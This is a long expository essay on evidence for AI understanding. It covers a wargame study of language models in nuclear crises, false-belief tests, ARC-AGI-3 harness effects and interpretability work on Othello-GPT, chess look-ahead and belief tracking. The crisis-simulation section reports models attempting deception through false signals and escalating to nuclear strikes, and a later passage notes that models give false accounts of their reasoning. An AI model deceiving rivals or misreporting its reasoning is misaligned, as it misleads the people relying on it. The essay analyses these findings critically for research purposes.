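The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these numbers. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

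Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with deadlines. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training gave it a preference for restraint, which it abandoned when it would otherwise have faced certain defeat.

Payne scored the forecasts by how far they were from the rival's actual move.

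| Model | Forecasts | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 190 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 280 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 180 | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne describes the models as generally accurate. He discusses the average errors as results for open-ended games, although his appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. More fundamentally, he doesn't compare the forecasts with the simplest alternative, guessing that the rival will repeat its last move, so nobody can tell from the averages whether the models beat that guess. Payne has published his code and full results, so other researchers could check.

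The scoring also makes some forecasts look better than they are. Twelve of the 30 actions lie between 0 and 100 points, from doing nothing to all-out conventional war. Someone who always guessed "Limited Military Probing", at 50 points, would be within 50 points of all twelve. At the top of the scale, a forecast just one step away from the actual action can be off by 125 points. A model's average error therefore depends heavily on how often its rivals used nuclear weapons or threatened to.

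The three models also had different rivals to predict. In GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself, neither side went above 125 points, and no model in the tournament chose an action below 0, so all the moves in that game fell within a narrow range from 0 to 125. The game accounts for about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts. Gemini, which had the largest average error, played most of its games under deadlines, when GPT-5.2 was most likely to change its behaviour.

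Two of the failures Payne describes can be compared directly with the simple guess. In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. Before the last turn, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had chosen "Major Conventional Operations", worth 80 points, for five turns in a row, and predicted that it would do so again. GPT-5.2, which was behind, instead launched a limited nuclear strike worth 450 points. The simple guess would have given the same forecast as Claude, so both missed by 370 points.

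In the other game, GPT-5.2's previous move had also been worth 80 points. Gemini predicted all-out conventional war, at 100, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, at 725, which an accident then raised to 1,000. Measured against the 725 that GPT-5.2 chose, Gemini missed by 625 points and the simple guess would have missed by 645.

Payne selected these cases because the forecasts went badly wrong, so they may not be typical. But the first prediction after a change is more informative than an average over many quiet turns, as in the example of the guard who moves. In the game over mineral deposits, the change had an obvious cause. A forecaster who considered what GPT-5.2 stood to lose would have had reason to expect something drastic on the last turn, whatever it had done before.

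Sometimes a model mentioned the danger and then ignored it. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but it predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which another accident turned into all-out war. This resembles GPT-4's behaviour in the Battle of the Sexes, but Gemini failed to use what it had said about its rival even in its forecast.

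### What the crisis simulation asked for

Payne's procedure required the models to assess their rivals, though the models supplied the content of the assessments. The first step of each turn included questions under the heading "Opponent Assessment (Theory of Mind)" about how well the rival could predict the model's moves, judge the model's credibility and reason about its own abilities. The second step required a forecast. Payne nevertheless calls the assessments unprompted in his introduction, and he writes in his abstract that the models show a "rich theory of mind" and attempt deception spontaneously.

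Deception was also part of the design, since the models had to state an intention and choose an action separately. According to the appendix on the decision process, a rival saw the stated intention, or signal, only on the next turn, when it could also see the action. If so, a false signal could damage or build a reputation, but it couldn't mislead the rival about the move it accompanied. Elsewhere Payne describes signals as communication within a turn, so it isn't entirely clear how much deception the game allowed.

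Some of the models' most striking judgements repeat what they had been told. Payne quotes GPT-5.2 describing Gemini as dangerously tolerant of risk and prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures", and says that such descriptions emerged organically. But GPT-5.2's briefing had already described the other leader in the same terms. Gemini similarly described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the profile of the leader it was playing. In Shanahan's terms, the models were playing characters whose traits somebody else had written.

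Payne's reply to this kind of objection is that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive behaviour when it changed sides. This is good evidence that the briefings didn't determine how the models played, but weaker evidence that a model worked out its rival's character from the rival's moves. A more direct test would be to give a model a false description of its rival and see how soon the model revised it in response to the rival's behaviour.

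Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames to study nuclear crises, praise the design but doubt what it can show. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders decide. They also point out that published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats, resolve and credibility than about backing down or accepting defeat. This could plausibly explain the models' readiness to escalate. It also means that fluent talk about credibility is weak evidence that a model has understood the particular rival it faces, because the same vocabulary suits almost any rival.

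In *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an anonymous critic, skyresearch, objects that Payne didn't test whether rewording the prompts would change the results. The post speculates about motives and gets some game counts wrong, but this objection has support elsewhere. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence.

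An earlier experiment, published by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found that the models couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models he tested did distinguish between their rivals in what they wrote, but it is uncertain how much this improved their forecasts.

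### Stories about what people believe

Psychologists' belief tests for children are simpler than a crisis simulation, and they make it easier to see which information a model uses. In a typical test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands that beliefs can be false will say that Sam expects to find chocolate.

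In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks, each with eight scenarios. In some scenarios the character had a false belief, and in others a small change, such as somebody telling her what was in the bag, gave her a true one. The scenarios also came in reversed versions, with the contents and the label swapped. A model solved a task only if it got all eight scenarios right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier studies. The matched scenarios rule out some shortcuts, such as always naming what is on the label.

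In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to standard false-belief tests could defeat a model that passed the original versions. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still said that she believed it contained chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read the label, and when she had filled the bag herself. The model seemed to be responding to a familiar kind of story without taking account of what Sam could see or knew.

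Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the successes, because a system that represents beliefs should handle simple changes in what a character perceives. That seems right for a general claim about theory of mind. But a model might represent beliefs well enough and still fail to infer that the contents of a transparent bag are visible. Testers can check this by asking separately whether Sam can see the popcorn.

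Passing Ullman's versions would be weaker evidence today than in 2023, since models may have been trained on his examples. A tester needs new changes, preferably ones that reverse the correct answer while keeping most of the wording.

A larger comparison by James Strachan and colleagues, published in 2024, tested models and 1,907 people on a range of tasks. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful because they don't know a crucial fact, while Llama 2 scored higher than people. Follow-up tests suggested that both faux pas scores were misleading. GPT-4 seemed able to identify the more likely explanation but tended not to commit to it, and Llama 2's score seemed to come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

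*SimpleToM*, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates knowing what someone believes from using that knowledge. In one story, a can of crisps in a shop has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The test asks three questions:

- Does Mary know that the crisps are mouldy?
- Will she pay for them or report the problem?
- If she pays, is that reasonable?

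GPT-4o answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but only about half of the second and about 15% of the third. Guessing would have scored about 50% on each of the last two. GPT-4o's score on the third means that it usually blamed people for ignoring facts they could not have known. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, did much better, but it too did worse on the later questions than on the first.

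GPT-4o's scores on the second and third questions rose above 90% with reminders about the character's state of mind and instructions tailored to the task. Like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, it could give the right information when asked directly but often failed to use it when the task only implied that it was relevant. This seriously limits a model that has to deal with people or opponents, because in ordinary situations nobody asks it what the other person knows before asking it what to do.

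Researchers still can't tell from these tests whether a system models a character's beliefs or applies a sufficiently detailed rule about who saw or heard what. They have therefore also looked for circuits that track those beliefs.

### Games without instructions

Belief tests describe familiar objects in ordinary language, so a model may have seen something similar in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, designed a set of small video games called ARC-AGI-3 to avoid this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design.

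The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, undoing the last action and selecting a cell. The player isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning. The designers used only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

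To make sure that luck wasn't enough, the designers checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps couldn't complete any level after the first. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, however long it takes, but trying everything lowers the score because it uses more actions.

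Counting actions makes the test more informative about understanding than counting wins would. To finish a new game in few actions, a player has to predict what untried actions would do, much as someone who understands why the coffee spilled can say what a harder knock would have done. A low score is harder to interpret because it can mean either that a system never finished a level or that it finished slowly.

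When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading AI systems all scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It was tested with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can carry over from one turn to the next, and the Standard harness allows only the notes the model writes.

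Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its previous work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

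OpenAI had already shown in July how much this kind of memory matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

A person who forgot her reasons for every move would also struggle with a new game, but her failure wouldn't show that she was unable to understand it. So the low scores of early 2026 probably understated what some models could work out. But the scores with the adapter belong to an embedded system, a model together with software that manages its memory. Claims about whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game should therefore specify the harness, since it usually can with one and almost always can with the other.

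ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It described unfamiliar games as short sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks very much like a world model, but to count as one, the rules would also have to guide Astra's play. A tester could change one rule in Astra's notes and see whether its next moves changed accordingly. The tester could also change how the game works halfway through and count how many actions Astra needs to notice and revise its notes.

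It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games are to a particular model. The foundation found that Gemini 3, while working on an earlier ARC test, used the test's number codes for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Its training had evidently included a good deal of ARC material. Keeping the scored games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games, and a new game might then be only a variation on a familiar type.

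Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show how a system would do against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wrote the games in advance and gave every player the same ones, whereas the program that beat KataGo was trained only against KataGo.

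## What interpretability can show about a system's grasp of its domain

KataGo's record of wins didn't reveal its trouble with rings of stones. Researchers who can examine a network's activations can look for what the network represents about its domain and test how it uses that information, without waiting for an opponent to expose a weakness.

Interpretability findings differ in strength. A researcher may show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, that the network uses it, or that the network uses it in a procedure that fits the domain.

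| Finding | Usual method | What it supports | How it can mislead | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | Train a probe | The activations carry the information | The probe may have worked out the answer itself | Train the same probe on a network with random weights |
| The network uses it | Change the activations | The information helps to produce the output | Almost any large disturbance changes the output | Predict the exact change beforehand, and compare it with the effect of an unrelated change |
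| The procedure fits the domain | Trace the steps from input to output | The network should handle untested cases within a stated range | The steps may suit only familiar cases | Find cases where a shortcut would give a different answer |

Evidence about how a system reaches its answers has to cover the steps as well as the result. One pupil may work out 12 × 15 by adding 150 and 30, and another by adding 120 and 60. Both get 180, so only their working shows which method each used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction for networks. An explanation can predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

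### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each new disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, such as C5 or F4, so a reader who wants to know a disc's colour has to follow every change since it was placed.

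In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million records of random legal Othello games. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

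The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the activations alone, whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while always answering "empty" would misclassify about 47%. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about the moves it receives, and a flexible probe can work out part of the board from that. But the same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% of squares on a random network. Its much lower error on the trained network is good evidence that the network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

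Li and colleagues changed this information to find out whether the network used it. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can move to the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's reading changed for one chosen square, and then let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing one.

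Across 1,000 positions, the altered network averaged 0.12 errors per position. The unaltered network's predictions, judged against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because it would make predictions worse without making them fit one particular imaginary board. The network also can't have learned what to do on impossible boards by memorizing games.

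Li and colleagues used similar alterations to see which squares mattered most to a predicted move. For the model trained on random games, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal. A version trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as one would expect of a model that had learned from people trying to win.

### What later studies of Othello-GPT added

Li and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks, so it was unclear how much of the board state the probes were computing themselves. Simple probes had been wrong about more than 20% of squares when discs were labelled black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. They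 could also alter the model's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The model's predictions of legal moves on the altered board then averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the alteration.

The same study found evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the whole board before finding the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet altering the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

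*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a doubt about how much of the board such models take into account. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the true board. It often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, and it tended to treat two boards as the same if they differed only in discs that didn't affect the legal next moves. This is compatible with the success of the probes, since a probe can find information that the model gives little weight when it learns a new task. But if the finding holds generally, what these models grasp is closer to "whatever decides which moves are legal" than to "the state of the board".

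Yuan and Søgaard (2025) worried that trained probes might pick up accidental correlations, so in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* they compared models directly. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and tried to map one model's activations onto another's. The models' representations matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier results. The match does make it less likely that the finding is an accident of one network or one probe. But models trained on the same games might also learn the same shortcuts, and a match between two models doesn't show that either uses the shared representations. After training on all the random games, the models also had error rates below 0.1% when producing one move but about 3% to 6% when producing two in a row.

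None of this explains how Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether a certain square is empty, to try to describe what individual neurons do. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the answers accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

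The researchers tested these descriptions by switching neurons off. Several lines of discs can each make a move to the same square legal. For each square, they chose one line and switched off the neurons that seemed to detect it. They then compared positions where that line made the move legal with control positions where a different line did. If the descriptions were right, most of the damage would be in the first group.

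For the 48 squares outside the central block of 16, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34.4% of the positions that depended on the chosen line and in 7.9% of the control positions. The difference suggests that the descriptions of the neurons are roughly right. But in most of the positions that depended on the line, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms that they missed.

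Othello-GPT appears to have a large collection of local rules for trapped discs, whereas a programmer would probably write a single rule and apply it to every square in every direction. Singh and colleagues describe one of the local rules, which Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This can be wrong, for instance if the move to A4 trapped discs only along another line, and other parts of the network then have to correct it.

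Such a collection can still fit the domain if its members together cover the lines that matter, and the very low error rate suggests that they nearly do. But this gives no reason to expect success on a larger board, which a programmer's general rule would handle easily. The evidence supports saying that Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal on an ordinary board, but not that the version trained on random games understands how to win, since its training didn't reward good moves over bad ones.

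### Looking ahead in chess

A strong chess player considers what will happen after a move. Chess programs usually do this with a search that programmers wrote, but a neural network might learn to do something similar. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs.

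A well-known combination shows what they were looking for. White moves the queen to g8, next to Black's king in the corner, and a black rook captures it. The rook now blocks the king's escape and no longer guards f7, so White's knight moves there and gives checkmate. Giving up the queen makes sense only because of the knight move that follows Black's reply.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which makes it possible to ask where information about a later move might be. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. They report three findings:

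- The activations on the square where the player's next move but one will end, which is f7 in the example, were unusually important to the choice of the first move.
- Some of the components that carry information between squares seemed to help the network consider later moves. One carried information "backward in time", from the destination of the later move to that of the first, or from f7 to g8.
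- A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The findings are harder to explain away together than separately. The probe shows that the information is present, the changes to individual squares show that the network uses it, and the components that connect the squares could be part of a procedure for looking ahead. The importance of f7 alone, for example, doesn't prove that the network is looking ahead, because a network that had merely memorised the pattern of a cornered king and a nearby knight would also need information about that square.

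The researchers chose puzzles in which the network was especially likely to look ahead, and they claim only that the representations of later moves are crucial in certain positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found that the network's behaviour depended heavily on the position. In some cases, the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it seemed to consider several lines of play.

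A line of play includes the opponent's replies. In the example, the knight's move works only because the rook has captured the queen, so a network that really looks ahead to f7 must account for the capture in some way. But it need not represent the capture as another player's choice. The later moves that Jenner and colleagues found are the best moves, so, like AlphaZero's search, they assume a strong opponent and include nothing about a particular opponent's habits or weaknesses. The findings therefore support a claim about Leela's understanding of chess much more than a claim about its understanding of opponents.

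Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network will choose the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether the look-ahead mechanism fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead, so the network's general learned preferences for certain moves can outweigh the result of its look-ahead in a particular position.

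### Keeping track of who believes what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) investigates the internal mechanism language models use to answer questions about what characters in stories believe.

They call what they found a *lookback*. It works rather like a cloakroom, where an attendant attaches one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half:

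1. As the model reads the story, it creates a piece of reference information, which corresponds to the number on the ticket.
2. It copies this information to two places. One copy, the *address*, stays with the information that the model may need later. The other, the *pointer*, goes to the place in the text where the model will need it.
3. When a question about a character's belief comes up, the model finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves what is stored there.

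In the Sally-Anne test, the model has to retrieve the place where Sally left the toy to answer a question about her belief, and the place where Anne put it to answer a question about where the toy is. A model that distinguishes the two places and retrieves the right one for each question has more than a general tendency to name the last place mentioned.

The same kind of evidence would strengthen a claim that a system understands an opponent. In the example of the guard and the thief, suppose a language model reads that the guard moved to the right door while the thief wasn't looking, and correctly predicts that the thief will use the right door. If the model gets this answer by following a pointer to where the thief *thinks* the guard is, then redirecting that pointer to where the guard really is should change the prediction to the left door. A habit table would have no such pointer to redirect.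 An unrelated change of the same size should not change the prediction.

This result still wouldn't settle whether the model represents the thief's belief or follows a rule about what he last saw or heard, because the information it retrieves could be a record of either. Whiten's idea of a shared inner state suggests checking whether the same information also guides the model's answers about whether the thief will be surprised and whether a lie would work on him. If one change to that information altered these answers and the original one in the right way, little would distinguish the record from a belief that the model attributes to the thief.

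There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the finding to real opponents. Prakash and colleagues think that lookbacks play a basic part in how models reason about text generally, so finding one isn't in itself a sign of theory of mind; that depends on what the model stores and retrieves. A reader of a story also learns who was in the room, whereas an opponent may reveal little besides his moves and may try to mislead. A model could track beliefs well when a text makes them clear but be poor at inferring them from play. It could also fail to act on them, as GPT-4 did in the Battle of the Sexes.

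### A traced diagnosis

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a medical diagnosis. They gave the model a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about.

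The model's leading answer was "visual disturbances", followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The model could have reached these answers by associating words in the description with words in the answer, or by recognising the disease and then recalling its other signs, as a doctor would.

The researchers distinguished these routes with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others while the model produced the answer. They made it in four steps:

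1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using units of which only a few are active at a time, so that each one is easier to interpret.
2. They recorded which of these units, or features, were active for this description.
3. They calculated how much each feature directly contributed to later ones.
4. They removed the less important connections from a graph that began with millions of them.

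The main route from the features for the woman's symptoms to the feature for visual disturbances went through features for preeclampsia. If the model had relied on word associations alone, the connections would have been direct. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active, representing an alternative explanation for her symptoms.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's leading recommendation changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is better evidence than a change to any other answer, because a model whose general medical competence had suffered might have suggested something irrelevant. Suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount would be a useful control. One could also activate the preeclampsia feature for a different patient and see whether the model began to ask about her eyesight.

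The graph is an approximation. The second network doesn't imitate the model perfectly, and whatever it misses appears in the graph as "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Some of the connections the researchers removed may have mattered a little. "The" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several features with slightly different contents. The suppression experiment partly makes up for these limits because it tests the effect on what the model recommends, but it doesn't confirm every connection in the graph.

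Tracing one answer also shows only how the model handled one case. The model might take a more direct route for a patient whose symptoms appear in a different order, or for a disease that medical texts describe in fixed phrases. Queloz and Beckmann think the finding can justify trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. That goes a little beyond a single answer, so a careful hospital would want to see the route traced for many patients. It would also want to check that relevant changes, such as a normal blood pressure or a patient who isn't pregnant, weaken the preeclampsia features and change the recommended question.

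A broader claim would need different evidence. The model connects preeclampsia with visual disturbances, but the graph doesn't show that the model represents *why* the disease affects eyesight. Someone could learn the same connection from a list of symptoms. Unlike the circuit for modular addition, a link between one disease and its symptoms isn't a general procedure, so it doesn't show how the model will handle other diseases.

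### From a concept to a belief

A preeclampsia feature can be active both in a model that considers the disease likely and in one that is trying to rule it out. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability research has paid too little attention to such differences. As The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports, he wants researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or suspecting that something is so. Believing that it is raining and wishing that it weren't are different attitudes to the same proposition. Finding the concept of war active in a system doesn't show whether the system believes that a war is happening or is trying to start one.

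Chalmers aims for what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, a new goal of making that move, and the move itself. He accepts that a complete log is impossible, since a system could have an unlimited number of attitudes.

Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. A probe that detects a black disc on a certain square comes close to finding a belief, because it identifies a whole proposition rather than just a concept. Sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, mostly identify concepts. Models that reason in words sometimes state their goals and judgements, but they often give false accounts of how they reached an answer.

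For a claim about an opponent, how the network treats a move matters as much as which move it represents. A representation of the knight's move to f7 inside Leela might be a plan if the knight is Leela's own, or something to prevent if it is the opponent's. The probe and the changes to individual squares show that the move is represented and matters, but not whether the network treats it as a plan or as something to prevent. One could test this by comparing how the same future move affects the network's choice when it is Leela's and when it is the opponent's.

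Chalmers thinks a system can have attitudes, in the sense he needs, without being conscious. Its states only have to function as beliefs and desires, and he is willing to say that a thermostat has very simple ones. Anyone convinced by the thermostat objection to Dennett will want a richer standard. But the distinction between belief and desire would remain useful under either standard, because the two lead a system to do different things.

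### Tracking a state and explaining it

A complete record of how Othello-GPT represents the board might still contain nothing that explains the game. According to Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argued in 2025 that tracking states and the transitions between them isn't enough for the richer kinds of understanding. They doubt that such a world model captures the insights that explain what happens.

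Experienced Othello players, for example, value the corners because a disc there keeps its colour until the end of the game. A line of discs can't continue past a corner, so the opponent can't trap the disc. If a system tracked every disc perfectly, the corner discs in its representation of the board would never change colour, but the system need not represent that general fact, the reason for it, or its importance for winning.

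The doubt is strongest against the claim that an accurate board representation amounts to understanding the whole game. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal. A move is legal because it traps a disc, and the network has neurons that detect the lines in which this happens. If a system could also use its world model to answer what-if questions about corners, it would be harder to say what explanatory insight it lacked.

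### Map users and mapmakers

Wu assumes for the sake of argument that a system has a rich model and uses it perfectly, then asks what this implies about its ability to acquire *another* model. The argument uses a map of six locations, some of which are connected by passages. The map has one entry for each of the 15 pairs of locations, recording whether a passage connects them.

Two programs, KEEPER and UPDATER, have the same accurate map and search it the same way. Each can determine whether a direct passage joins any two locations, whether any route connects them, and which route is shortest. Both work out their answers from the map instead of looking them up in a table of routes, and they can find routes that the mapmaker never thought of.

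Both programs then receive reports about a different place, also with six locations, covering whether there is a passage between each of the 15 pairs. UPDATER uses the reports to make a new map and can soon find its way around. KEEPER has no procedure for turning reports into a map, so it keeps the old one. A tester who had asked every possible question about the old place would have found no difference between the programs, because they differ only in what they do with evidence about a new one.

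KEEPER might also be able to install a new map if given a complete one. Wu therefore distinguishes between acquiring a model from a full description and learning it from observations. In another of Wu's cases, a program can apply any of six rules for classifying devices once somebody states the rule. Six well-chosen examples would be enough to identify the right rule, but the program cannot infer it from them.

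The five parts of Wu's table separate these achievements, but they aren't grades of intelligence. A program might keep a map for years without being able to make one, and another might make excellent maps but lose them whenever it restarts.

| What the evidence establishes | What it supports | What would need more evidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and the tracking affects what it does | Recognising that thing across the range of presentations tested | Learning to recognise something new | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
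| The system applies a rule or model by a method that works | Correct answers throughout the method's range, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or model | Othello-GPT's board, modular addition |
| The system repeatedly acquires new rules or models from complete descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning from examples or observations | Learning a game from its written rules |
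| The system repeatedly acquires them from sufficient observations | Learning from observations of that kind | Choosing which observations to make | Solving a puzzle from sample inputs and outputs |
| The system keeps and reuses what it has acquired after an interruption | Retention under those conditions | Longer or broader retention | A map that survives a restart |

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello experiments support the conclusion that language models build world models, which he connected with a qualified kind of understanding. Wu thinks this is right if it means that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. But the representation formed during training, while an outside procedure was adjusting the network's weights. The experiments don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from a few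 examples, or decide which moves to try in order to learn them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the trained system has the model, but the capacity to build it belonged to a larger system that included the training procedure.

KEEPER is meant to show only that perfect use of a model doesn't logically guarantee the ability to build another, and a possible case is enough to show that. The fact that Wu designed KEEPER to fail would be a good objection only if Wu were claiming that real networks resemble it. Many real systems do learn from examples they receive while running, and Wu credits them with this in the table where researchers have evidence of it. Most people learned their geography from maps that somebody else made, and no one denies that they understand where things are.

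Opponent models that otherwise look alike can differ in whether the system learned them by observing its opponent. The program that beat KataGo got its model by running KataGo's own network, so its victories aren't evidence that it could have built one by watching KataGo play. Shannon's penny-matching machine builds its table of each player's habits from that player's choices.

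## When behaviour and inner mechanisms point different ways

A network can fail a test although it contains a sound procedure for the task, and it can pass by using a shortcut. A tester who sees only its answers may therefore disagree with a researcher who examines its activations. For example, one group of researchers concluded that networks trained on routes through Manhattan had no proper map of the city, but another group later found an accurate map inside one of them.

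### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of New York taxi rides to create routes. They wrote each route as a list giving the starting intersection, the destination and then every move, such as north or south-west. They then trained networks to predict the next item on these lists. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from nearly shortest ones, and some from random walks through the streets. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

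On ordinary tests, nearly all the moves the networks ranked highest were legal, and the network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases. But legal moves can be poor evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

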